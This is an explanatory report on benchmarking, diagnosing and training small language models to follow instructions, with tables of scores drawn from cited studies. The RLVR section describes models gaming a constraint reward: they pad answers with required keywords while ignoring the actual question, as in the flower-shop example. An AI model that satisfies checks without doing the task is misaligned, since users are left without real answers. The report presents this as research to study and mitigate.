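A prompt can also be demanding because its input is long. *LIFBENCH* (2024) has 2,766 instructions about long lists, single documents and collections of documents, with inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. A typical task is to find an item in a list by its position and return it in a set format. Programs award points for each part of the reply, so a score of 0.5 means the model earned half the available points, not that it passed half the prompts. The last column shows how much a model's score varied with input length (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and lower is better.

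| Model | Overall score | Variation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.491 | 0.199 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.519 | 0.250 |
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M | 0.523 | 0.193 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.694 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.706 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o | 0.758 | 0.086 |

The small models scored about 17 to 27 points below the larger ones. Most models of every size scored lower as the input grew, especially beyond 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The small models did not always lose more, since the 70B Llama model's score varied more with length than the 8B model's.

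Performance also depended on the kind of requirement. Most models, including small ones, kept following formatting requirements at all lengths, while the ability to pick out the relevant part of the input fell most. Larger models had a clearer advantage in copying text exactly, handling numbers and keeping track of positions. Many of the small models' failures on long inputs are therefore probably failures to find or copy the right material rather than to follow a format. Instruction tuning also mattered more than size in some cases. InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M scored 0.10 higher than the 70B Llama model that had no instruction tuning.

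These scores are limited evidence about system messages for two reasons. *LIFBENCH* puts the specific instruction at the end of the prompt, after the long text, whereas a system message comes first and the model has to apply it thousands of tokens later. The testers also shortened some of the longest inputs to fit the Qwen models, which could have removed material those models needed.

### Several turns

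In a conversation, earlier instructions usually still apply when the user adds new ones. Multi-IF, a 2024 benchmark covered in Kutomanov's survey, extends IFEval prompts to three turns, adding one requirement at the second and another at the third. It has 4,501 conversations in eight languages. All 14 models in the original study did worse with every turn, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 87.7 to 70.7 percent. As the conversations went on, the models more often broke requirements they had met earlier.

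By the third turn, though, the model also has more requirements to meet, so its score would fall even if it forgot nothing, because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply. SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in the same survey, separates the two effects by running conversations for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11 percent with only one constraint and by more than 38 percent with several constraints from the start. If four constraints each became 11 percent less likely to be met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four would fall by 37 percent. Length alone therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, and multiplication could account for much of the additional loss.

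Forgetting explains only part of the loss over time. In MMMT-IF, another test that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns while requirements on the form of the answers accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by 22.3 points. The models could therefore follow many requirements that they had failed to find or use when these appeared only earlier in the conversation. However, *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reports that models could reproduce earlier instructions well but still failed to combine them. Larger models reasoned better across turns but also had trouble when instructions conflicted.

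The strongest models also show these losses. It is less clear whether small models lose more per turn. For example, Qwen's MultiChallenge score for Qwen3.5-9B is a single total for whole conversations, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall was already present in the first reply. A tester can find out by giving the model the same constraints in one message and then spread over several, and comparing the results.

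### Splitting a request into yes-or-no questions

Programs can't check whether a message is polite or whether a summary leaves out the main point. Most tests of such requirements use a judge model, a language model that reads the prompt and grades the reply. A single grade for the whole reply is hard to interpret, so benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 broke requests into parts.

InFoBench divides 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. A request adapted from *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method. The user has to pick up a son and wants a polite 20-word text message asking a supervisor for leave. A model might write, "Hello Ms Chen, I need to pick up my son today. May I please leave work at three?"

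| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the reply a text message? | yes |
| Is it addressed to the supervisor? | yes |
| Does it ask for leave? | yes |
| Is it polite? | yes |
| Does it have 20 words? | no (18) |

The reply passes four of the five questions, so it scores 80 percent. It scores zero if the test counts only replies that meet every requirement. The wording of the last question also matters, because a judge that read "20 words" as an upper limit would have passed the reply.

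FollowBench instead starts with a request that has one constraint and adds one more at each level, up to five. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or the pattern set by examples. At each level, the soft satisfaction rate is the same as instruction-level accuracy, and the hard satisfaction rate is the same as prompt-level accuracy. If a model's replies to the five versions of one request meet 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 constraints, its soft rates are 100, 100, 67, 75 and 80 percent, and its hard rates are 100, 100, 0, 0 and 0 percent.

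FollowBench is less useful for measuring how fast models' performance declines. Its set of mixed constraints has only 17 prompts at each level, and Harada and colleagues point out that models sometimes score higher on a harder level than on an easier one.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) report more recent scores for several models on both benchmarks and IFEval in *Replay Failures as Successes*. They used programs to check constraints such as length and DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge the rest, and counted a reply as a success only if it met every constraint.

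| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.2 | 58.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 61.5 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 83.4 | 76.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 60.6 |

The 4B model beats the older 7B model on all three tests. It scores within 4 points of GPT-4.1 on InFoBench, a gap that could be due to chance with 500 requests, and about 10 points below it on FollowBench. Small models can therefore do fairly well on requirements about meaning and style as well as format.

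Comparing scores from different papers can be badly misleading. Yang and colleagues report an average of 77.5 on InFoBench for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, far above the 60.6 for GPT-4.1 in the table. The older figure is probably the percentage of questions answered with a yes, while the 60.6 is the percentage of requests passed in full. InFoBench averages 4.5 questions per request, so a model that passes 60.6 percent of requests would get about 89 percent of the questions right if its failures were independent. The judges also differ. Yang and colleagues note that earlier scores can't be compared with new ones because OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4 that many papers had used as a judge.

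### How reliable judge models are

Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a judge with a program on instructions that both could check. With five instructions, 57.4 percent of replies met all of them according to the program, and 81.5 percent according to GPT-4o. With ten instructions, the figures were 21.3 and 65.7 percent. The program's results match GPT-4o's scores in the main experiment, so GPT-4o was apparently grading its own replies.

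The judge looks much worse at ten instructions than at five, but its error rate may not have changed. With ten instructions, 78.7 percent of replies broke at least one rule. The judge must have wrongly passed at least 44.4 percent of all replies, which is 56 percent of the bad ones. The same calculation for five instructions gives 57 percent. The inflation grew because there were more bad replies to accept, so a lenient judge inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. This is a serious problem when small models are tested on long lists of rules.

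Judges also mistake general quality for compliance. In LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark for judges, the judge picks which of two replies to a request better follows the instructions. According to Tripathi and colleagues, it showed that an engaging reply can lead a judge to overlook violations. They also list three biases known from other work: judges favour longer replies, replies in a particular position, and their own output. This may be why Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench, which uses a judge, while breaking far more of the constraints in IFEval.

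The study by Tripathi and colleagues is open to this bias. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the 13 models compared, and ranked third. The researchers chose it because its grades best matched those of human graders on part of the data. That is some reassurance, but they would need a second judge to rule out favouritism.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, argue that LLMBar can't measure how well a judge detects violations, because the better of two replies may still break a rule and the worse one may break none. In January 2026 they released VIFBench, which has 820 replies, each labelled with the exact constraints it violates. A judge decides whether a single reply complies, so the test can show which violations the judge misses.

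The same team built a checker in which a language model first lists the constraints in a prompt and how they relate, for example that one applies only if another does. The model then writes a Python program for each constraint that code can test and a short question to a judge for each one that depends on meaning. A logic solver combines the results. On VIFBench, this method did significantly better than judges that assess the whole prompt and response in one step. The model may still miss a constraint when it makes the list, and the checker won't test that constraint.

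Checking programs also make errors. When Anand and Chattaraj audited theirs in a pilot, they changed 8 percent of the verdicts. They later compared 19 programs with about 500 human labels. Eighteen matched the labels every time, and one matched them 80 percent of the time. The audit also uncovered a bug in the rule about titles. But once a program is fixed, it stays fixed and applies the same rule to every model.

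### Choosing between a program, a judge and a person

A program should check every requirement that can be stated exactly. A judge model is suitable when the answer depends on meaning, provided that it gets one question at a time and a person has tested it on similar replies. People should check the reply themselves when missing a violation would have serious consequences, or when the rule is so vague that they must first agree on what it means.

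| Rule | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Use at most 120 words | Program |
| End with a case number in the given format | Program |
| Answer only from the supplied documents | Judge, with a person checking a sample |
| Sound sympathetic when the customer complains | Judge, after several people have agreed on examples |
| Never promise a refund | Person reads every reply that the judge flags, and a random sample of the others |

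To test the judge, a person labels a random sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. Let a be the share of compliant replies that the judge passes, b the share of non-compliant replies that it passes, and J the share of all replies that it passes. The true compliance rate is then:

s = (J − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose the judge passes 95 percent of the compliant replies in the sample and 30 percent of the noncompliant ones. If it passes 82 percent of the replies in the full test, the estimated compliance rate is (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or 80 percent. The correction becomes unreliable as the pass rates for compliant and noncompliant replies get closer, because the judge is then barely distinguishing between them.

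The least certain estimate is usually b, the share of rule-breaking replies that the judge passes. If 20 of 200 labelled replies break the rule and the judge passes 6 of them, b is 30 percent with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The tester can reduce this error by adding replies with known violations to the labelled set, as long as the violations resemble the small model's actual mistakes.

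## Finding out why a small model fails

When a test shows that a small model breaks a rule, the evaluator still has to find out why, because a model that can't count words needs a different remedy from one that never saw the required format in training. Seven causes are plausible, and several can act at once. There is fairly strong evidence that training after pretraining matters and that a familiar answer can override an instruction. There is much less evidence about compression. Larger models usually score better, but that doesn't show that small size is the cause.

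### Too little training on stated requirements

A model learns to follow stated requirements mainly after pretraining, from much smaller datasets. If few prompts in those datasets set a word limit, the model may never learn to keep to one. The Qwen team attributed Qwen2-7B-Instruct's weakness to a similar cause, since they planned to fix it with better post-training data.

The best evidence comes from comparing models of the same size that were trained differently. Lim and Lim ran their quiz questions on three successive versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

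| Version | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.65 | 49.55 | 8.44 |
| 0.2 | 43.03 | 56.54 | 24.73 |
| 0.3 | 56.63 | 58.62 | 45.38 |

Accuracy rose by 9 points with numbers, the easiest labels, and by 37 points with Roman numerals. The model therefore improved far more at using the required labels than at answering the questions. Results from the two Phi-3 models also suggest that training is the cause, because the 14B version, like the 3.8B one, did well with numbers and failed completely with letters.

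Lim and Lim also tested five models without instruction tuning and traced the preference for certain labels back to them. Pretraining seems to create the preference, and instruction tuning then does not remove it.

To check whether a model fails because it lacks training on a format, an evaluator can ask for two formats that are equally simple but not equally common, such as a list with ordinary numbers and one with Roman numerals. If the model manages only the common one, it probably lacks training on the other. The evaluator can also add a few worked examples to the prompt. If they fix the problem, the model could already produce the format but hadn't learned to do so on request.

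### A familiar answer overrides the request

A model that has seen "The capital of France is Paris" countless times will tend to write "Paris" even when the prompt forbids that word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this tendency in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each call for a one-word answer. For each prompt, Rana calculated P₀, the probability that the model gives the expected word when nothing forbids it. The model then answered 16 times with an instruction not to use that word. This curve fits the results:

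chance of a violation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

The predicted violation rate is 5 percent when P₀ is 0, 17 percent when it is 0.5 and 45 percent when it is 1. The fit describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

The upward slope alone is weak evidence, because a model that ignored the instruction completely would use the forbidden word at a rate of P₀, and its violations would rise even faster. The violation rate at high P₀ is more informative. When P₀ was at least 0.8, the model still used the word in 44 percent of its answers, so the instruction had a large effect but often failed to keep the word out.

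Naming a forbidden word can also make the model more likely to use it. On 62 of the 1,004 prompts where the word's starting probability (P₀) was below 0.2, the model's most probable answer under the instruction contained the forbidden word. Rana notes that the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average in these cases. The average is partly a result of how Rana selected the cases, because a word that starts with a low probability usually has to become more probable to appear in the top answer, but it is still notable that any such cases occurred.

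The small Qwen3.5 models that kept choosing the correct quiz option when told to pick a wrong one may have done so out of habit, or because they couldn't do the extra step. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by asking a question whose usual answer is the same output. For example, a model might give 12 when told to double the answer to a word problem about 5 apples and 7 apples. If it gives 24 when asked for twice the sum of 5 and 7, it can do the arithmetic, so habit is the more likely cause.

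### Missing skills, such as counting words

Some instructions require a skill that the model lacks. A token may be a whole word or part of one, so the number of tokens doesn't give the number of words. Tokens also don't show their letters separately. To write exactly 100 words, a model has to count words as it writes and plan its content so that the text ends at the hundredth word.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found some evidence for this explanation when they compared IFEval outputs with and without written reasoning. Reasoning first, which lets a model count in a draft, helped models use the letter "q" six times or include exactly 15 capitalised words. But it also led them to exceed word limits and add explanations that broke other rules.

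Vasileva found that large models often come close to meeting such a requirement but still fail. When told not to repeat any word, they earned an average partial score of 78.6 percent but passed the strict check only 28.4 percent of the time. Vasileva concludes that the models understood the rule but couldn't keep to it. That may be right, but if the partial score is the share of words that don't repeat, ordinary short texts would also score fairly well.

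Poor counting can't explain every length failure, since Qwen3-8B often failed when the limit rose from 600 to 610 words.

An evaluator can give the model the same task with limits of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words and compare the lengths of the replies. If they are all about 250 words, the limit had no effect. If they rise with the limit but miss it by 10 or 20 words, the model followed the instruction but counted badly. The evaluator can also ask the model how many words a finished paragraph contains, which tests counting separately from planning.

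### A requirement that fades during the reply

At each step, a model uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. The attention weights add up to 1, so each token in the prompt tends to get a smaller share as the text grows. A model might therefore pick up a requirement at the start but stop applying it later.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how quickly a prompt's effect on a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) fades. Xiang ran Pythia and Qwen models on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, so any difference in the hidden states over that text had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is about 0.55 to 0.7. With α at 0.6, the difference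 falls to about a quarter of its size when t grows tenfold.

A weaker trace doesn't necessarily mean the model breaks the rule. In normal use the model writes the text itself, and once a reply starts in Spanish, it is likely to continue in Spanish. But attention does seem to matter, because artificially increasing attention to the instruction made Xiang's models follow it more often, though it also made them repeat the instruction in their replies.

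Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for signs of failure before the reply began. They gave four models, from about 4 to 13 billion parameters, the same 100 tasks with each of five types of IFEval constraint. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would comply. The prediction scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for ranking every success above every failure. They also tried to improve compliance by shifting the hidden states in the direction the probe associated with success.

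| Model | Prediction, new tasks | Prediction, new constraint types | Compliance, unchanged | Shifted toward success | Shifted at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71% | 74% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61% | 65% | 54% |

The probe could predict many failures before the model began its reply, which suggests that the model did not fail in those cases by losing track of the requirements as it wrote. The probe worked on new tasks but did little better than guessing on new types of constraint, so the team found no general signal of instruction-following.

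The probe may also have learned only to recognise the type of constraint. Phi-3-mini followed one of the five types every time, so recognising that type would have been enough to predict those successes. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) illustrates the problem with probes that predicted which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 65.0 percent of the time, but guessing from how often each ingredient was usually left out was right 77.4 percent of the time. The probe also scored 77.4 percent at one layer, and only modestly higher in the middle layers. An evaluator who uses a probe should compare its accuracy with that of guessing from the success rate for each type of constraint.

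Shifting the hidden states gives better evidence that the signal affects behaviour, because random shifts lowered compliance. But the gains were only 2 to 6 points, and the team trained the probe on the same data it used for this test.

Attention weights are a poor way to diagnose a single failure, because studies disagree about what they show:

- In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer reduced attention to the constraints. The reduction was larger when reasoning caused a failure.
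- Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found more attention to the constraints in failed runs. Here, though, a failure meant a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, not a broken constraint.
- Rana found almost identical attention to the forbidden word in failures and successes.

Fading can't explain Rana's failures either, because the answers are only one word long. Rana took a run with the instruction and replaced some of its hidden states with those from a run without it. The forbidden word's probability changed only when the replaced states were in the late layers, roughly 20 to 27 of the model's 28. In failures, those layers favoured the usual word more strongly and attention opposed it less. The instruction was available to the model but had too little effect on the final choice. *LLMs Know the Constraint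 But Do Not Use It* (2026) makes a similar argument about requirements that a prompt implies but doesn't state, though its models include GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which are much larger than the models discussed here.

Fading is more plausible in long conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents increasingly break prohibitions as a conversation goes on but keep including what they were told to include. The paper attributes this mainly to reduced attention to the original rule. It also gives another explanation that fits its data: each reply with a required phrase serves as an example for the next, while a reply that correctly leaves out a bullet list gives the model nothing to copy.

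To check whether a requirement's influence fades as the response gets longer, the evaluator can record where each violation first occurs, then rerun the prompt with the requirement repeated just before the answer. Fading is probably the cause if violations start late and the repetition removes them. It is unlikely if the first sentence already breaks the rule.

### Later training for mathematics or code

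Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for continuing to follow other requirements. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a benchmark called MathIF. It has 420 prompts, each with a mathematics problem and one to three constraints from a list of 15, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The problems range from primary-school exercises to competition questions. A program checks whether the response meets the constraints, and the answer to the problem is scored separately.

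The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.71 percent of prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, did so in 9.05 percent. The comparison may be unfair to the specialist, because that model doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer, so the program that checks the constraints may have checked both.

The team's experiment is more informative because it compares the same model before and after training. They started with pretrained Qwen2.5 models and trained them on mathematics in several ways. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of MathIF prompts on which the model met every constraint, and the second is its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

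| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 10.00 / 1.21 | 15.95 / 13.59 |
| Imitating a larger model's reasoning | 7.86 / 4.20 | 7.86 / 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.86 / 12.54 | 7.62 / 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.52 / 14.58 | 10.48 / 28.39 |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 10.95 / 11.17 | 14.52 / 24.80 |

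For the 7B model, imitation followed by reinforcement learning more than doubled mathematics accuracy and halved compliance. The drop in compliance is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the 1.5B model's drop is only about one standard error. The small reward for marking off the reasoning preserved most of the 7B model's compliance, so specialisation doesn't have to cause a large loss. These models had no instruction tuning to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how much compliance an instruction-tuned assistant would lose.

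Other comparisons also find lower scores for models trained on long reasoning, but they disagree on how much lower. On IFEval, Qi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 80.6 percent of constraints, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a related model trained on long reasoning, met 71.6 percent. Li and colleagues scored the same two models at 63.6 and 30.9. The gap is 9 points in one study and almost 33 in the other, so much of it must depend on how the testers ran the models.

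Long reasoning may reduce compliance by putting more text between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues found that models complied less when they reasoned for longer, including when the team forced them to continue. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.81 to 59.29 percent, but a 1.5B model's only from 17.14 to 21.66 percent. Both models then solved fewer of the problems. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance on their tests. Reasoning can also help. In the customer-query study by Tripathi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,094 rules with thinking on and 1,202 with it off.

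Instruction tuning can weaken a skill the model already had. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared coding models before and after instruction tuning on completing a function from a description and on filling a gap in existing code. With tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score rose from 39.74 to 46.50 percent on one completion test but fell from 79.94 to 74.93 percent on a test of filling in single lines.

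The DeepSeek-Coder results include much larger losses, but not all of them are reliable. The paper reports that the 1.3B model's score on one gap-filling test fell from 61.96 to 24.10 percent after tuning, but its problem-by-problem counts show the tuned model solving 55 more problems than the original. On another gap-filling test, both sets of figures show a large loss for the 33B model, from 64.26 to 11.02 percent. The team saw tuned models add unnecessary code around the missing part, so some of these failures may be due to the format of the output rather than weaker coding ability.

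To check whether specialisation is causing the failure, an evaluator can test the specialised model and a general model of the same size and family on the same constraints. Using both mathematics and everyday prompts shows whether the weakness is limited to the specialised model's subject.

### Compressing the weights

Compression rounds each weight to one of fewer values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token, which matters most when two tokens are nearly tied, such as "B" and "2" at the start of a quiz answer.

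The measured effects of compression are mostly small, but few of them concern instruction following. Compressing Qwen3-14B lowered its score only slightly on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. LFM2.5-2.6B scored about the same on IFBench when Artificial Analysis tested a compressed version on phones as it did in Liquid AI's own tests, which apparently used no compression. This comparison is rough because different testers produced the scores.

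Compression alone also can't explain the option-label failures that Lim and Lim found, because Qwen2.5-7B handled all three kinds of label well at the same 4-bit precision. Compression may still have made other models worse.

Compression is the easiest cause to check. The evaluator runs the same prompts on the 16-bit and compressed versions with greedy decoding, then counts the prompts that only one version passes. If the compressed version fails many prompts that the original passes, and the reverse is rare, compression caused those failures.

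### Size itself

Larger models in the same family usually follow instructions better. In the IFEval results from Qi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Instruct models met 53.8 percent of constraints at 1.5B, 80.6 at 7B, 86.7 at 14B, 87.4 at 32B and 90.8 at 72B. Most of the improvement came between 1.5B and 7B.

The relationship is less regular on MathIF, where Fu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models. The models met every constraint on 27.86 percent of prompts at 0.6B, 30.24 at 1.7B, 44.05 at 4B, 37.86 at 8B, 50.71 at 14B and 43.81 at 32B. The drops at 8B and 32B are each about two standard errors, so they could be partly due to chance, but size doesn't determine the score. Farajidizaji and Raina found a similar exception on one arithmetic dataset, where their 27B model repeated the original answer more often than the 9B model.

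Even a steady rise wouldn't prove that size is the direct cause. Developers may train the models in a family differently, for example by having the small ones imitate the large ones. Larger models are also better at two-step tasks when they can't write out the first step, so size may help by supplying a skill that the instruction needs. A fairer test would be to train models of several sizes on identical data and compare them on instructions that require no difficult skill.

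Comparisons across model families show how much causes other than size matter. LFM3-1.7B outscores models several times its size on IFEval and IFBench, which shows that a model this small can follow short, checkable instructions. Teaching a small model to do so may still be harder, or may weaken it elsewhere, such as in factual knowledge.

An evaluator can't change a model's size and keep everything else the same, so the practical check is to test a larger model from the same family and another small model from a different developer. If only the larger model succeeds, size may matter. If the other small model also succeeds, size isn't the obstacle for that task.

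### From symptom to check

It saves time to start with compression and the position of the first violation, because these checks need no new prompts.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows common formats but not equally simple, unusual ones | Too little training on stated requirements | Add a few worked examples to the prompt |
| The model gives the standard answer when told to give another | Habit | Ask for the same output as the normal answer to a different question |
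| Replies get longer as the limit rises, but miss it by a few words | Missing counting or planning skill | Ask the model to count the words in a finished text |
| Replies start correctly and break the rule later | Requirement fades during the reply | Repeat the requirement just before the answer |
| A mathematics or coding model solves the problem but breaks the format | Later specialisation | Run a general model of the same family and size |
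| The model fails on a phone but passes on a server | Compression, or different settings | Run the 16-bit and compressed versions with identical settings |
| Every small model tested fails and larger ones pass | Size, or a skill that comes with it | Try small models from other developers, then test the skill separately |

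## Training and prompting a small model to follow instructions

More training can help a model that was trained too little on following stated requirements. The best-documented method raised an 8B model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but it made the model's answers to ordinary requests worse. Someone who can't retrain a model can still turn on thinking mode, reword the prompt, force the output into a fixed structure, or check each output and retry if it fails. Retrying can help a great deal, but a checker that accepts bad outputs removes most of the benefit.

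### Rewarding each constraint the model meets

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's outputs, and no reward model has to predict what people would prefer. In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues used it to train models on constraints, in five steps:

1. They took requests from TÜLU 3's instruction-tuning data and attached at least one constraint to each, and up to six in some runs. A list of known conflicts kept out impossible combinations.
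2. The model wrote 16 outputs for each prompt, sampled at temperature 1.
3. A program checked every output against every constraint.
4. The results were combined into one reward for each output.
5. An algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make the outputs with higher rewards more likely.

Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight graphics cards. The reward for an output is

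reward = Σᵢ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ

where vᵢ is the result of the check on constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that let the developer make some constraints count for more. If both are 1 and vᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is simply the number of constraints met.

The last step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the others for the same prompt. In its standard form, GRPO calculates an output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

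Suppose the prompt is "Why do cats purr? Use at least 12 words, use no commas, and include the word 'calm' at least twice." Here is a group of four outputs instead of 16.

| Output | 12 words | No commas | "Calm" twice | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats often purr to stay calm and to keep their kittens calm too. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| Purring helps cats stay calm, and it may calm their kittens too. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
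| Cats purr when they feel calm and safe in a familiar place. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| To stay calm. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the first output's advantage is (3 − 2) ÷ 0.71, or 1.41. If all the outputs had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. An output that repeated the word "calm" twelve times would also get a reward of 3, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the output explains purring.

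### What improved, and what made the difference

The table shows TÜLU 3 8B's scores at different stages of training. The targeted RLVR started from the preference-trained version rather than the released one, which had already gone through a more general round of RLVR. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's answers. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

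| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| Preference-trained (DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Released TÜLU 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| DPO, then targeted RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Preference training added 8.3 points on IFEval but only 4.8 on IFBench. Targeted RLVR added 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench, so it helped much more than preference training on constraints that the model had not practised. The gains varied by type of constraint.

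| Type of constraint | Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | IFEval | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Count | IFBench | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | IFBench | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | IFBench | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentence | IFBench | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The model went from almost never meeting IFBench's word constraints to meeting them nearly half the time. It still failed most of the sentence constraints. The small gain in counting could be due to chance, since IFBench categories average only about 43 prompts each.

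Pyatkin and colleagues then varied the training data. Attaching up to five or six constraints to a prompt worked better than attaching up to three, even though neither test has more than three in a prompt, so practice on harder combinations seems to help with easier ones. A model trained on a wider range of numerical limits than IFEval uses did as well on IFEval as one trained on exactly its range, and often better. Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most, while leaving out letter-case or format constraints made little difference.

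The team also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. To build the response pairs for DPO, they sampled outputs from five models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Even the best model met every constraint in only 26 percent of its outputs, and the models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Starting from the preference-trained TÜLU model, GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67, a gap of more than four standard errors. On IFBench, they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so GRPO's advantage is clear only on IFEval's familiar constraints. GRPO's IFBench score was also far below the main run's 44.6, perhaps because this comparison used only prompts that at least one of the five models had solved.

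### Answers that satisfy only the constraints

Targeted RLVR barely changed the model's knowledge and mathematics scores but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, a prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and four other keywords. The model kept repeating the required words in bold and ignored the pricing question.

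Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate outputs on IFEval and IFBench as answers to the request with its constraints removed. The ratings were lower after RLVR than before. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet can't be a very good summary. But the requests in AlpacaEval 2 mostly have no such constraints, so the lower score there suggests that the model became worse at answering in general.

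To address this, the team adds a quality signal from a reward model. If an output's constraint reward V is above zero, they add 1 to it when the reward model scores the output above 7 (roughly the average) and subtract 0.5 otherwise. In the cat example, the reward for "calm" written twelve times would fall from 3 to 2.5, while the reward for a good answer with one stray comma would rise from 2 to 3.

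A model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the original 33.5. It scored 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. The researchers describe this as slightly lower instruction following, but on IFBench the model kept less than a quarter of the 19-point gain. One possible reason is that, with these weights, a good answer that breaks one constraint gets a higher reward than a poor answer that breaks none, so the training favours quality over full compliance. The mixed run also used 8 outputs per prompt instead of 16, which may have contributed.

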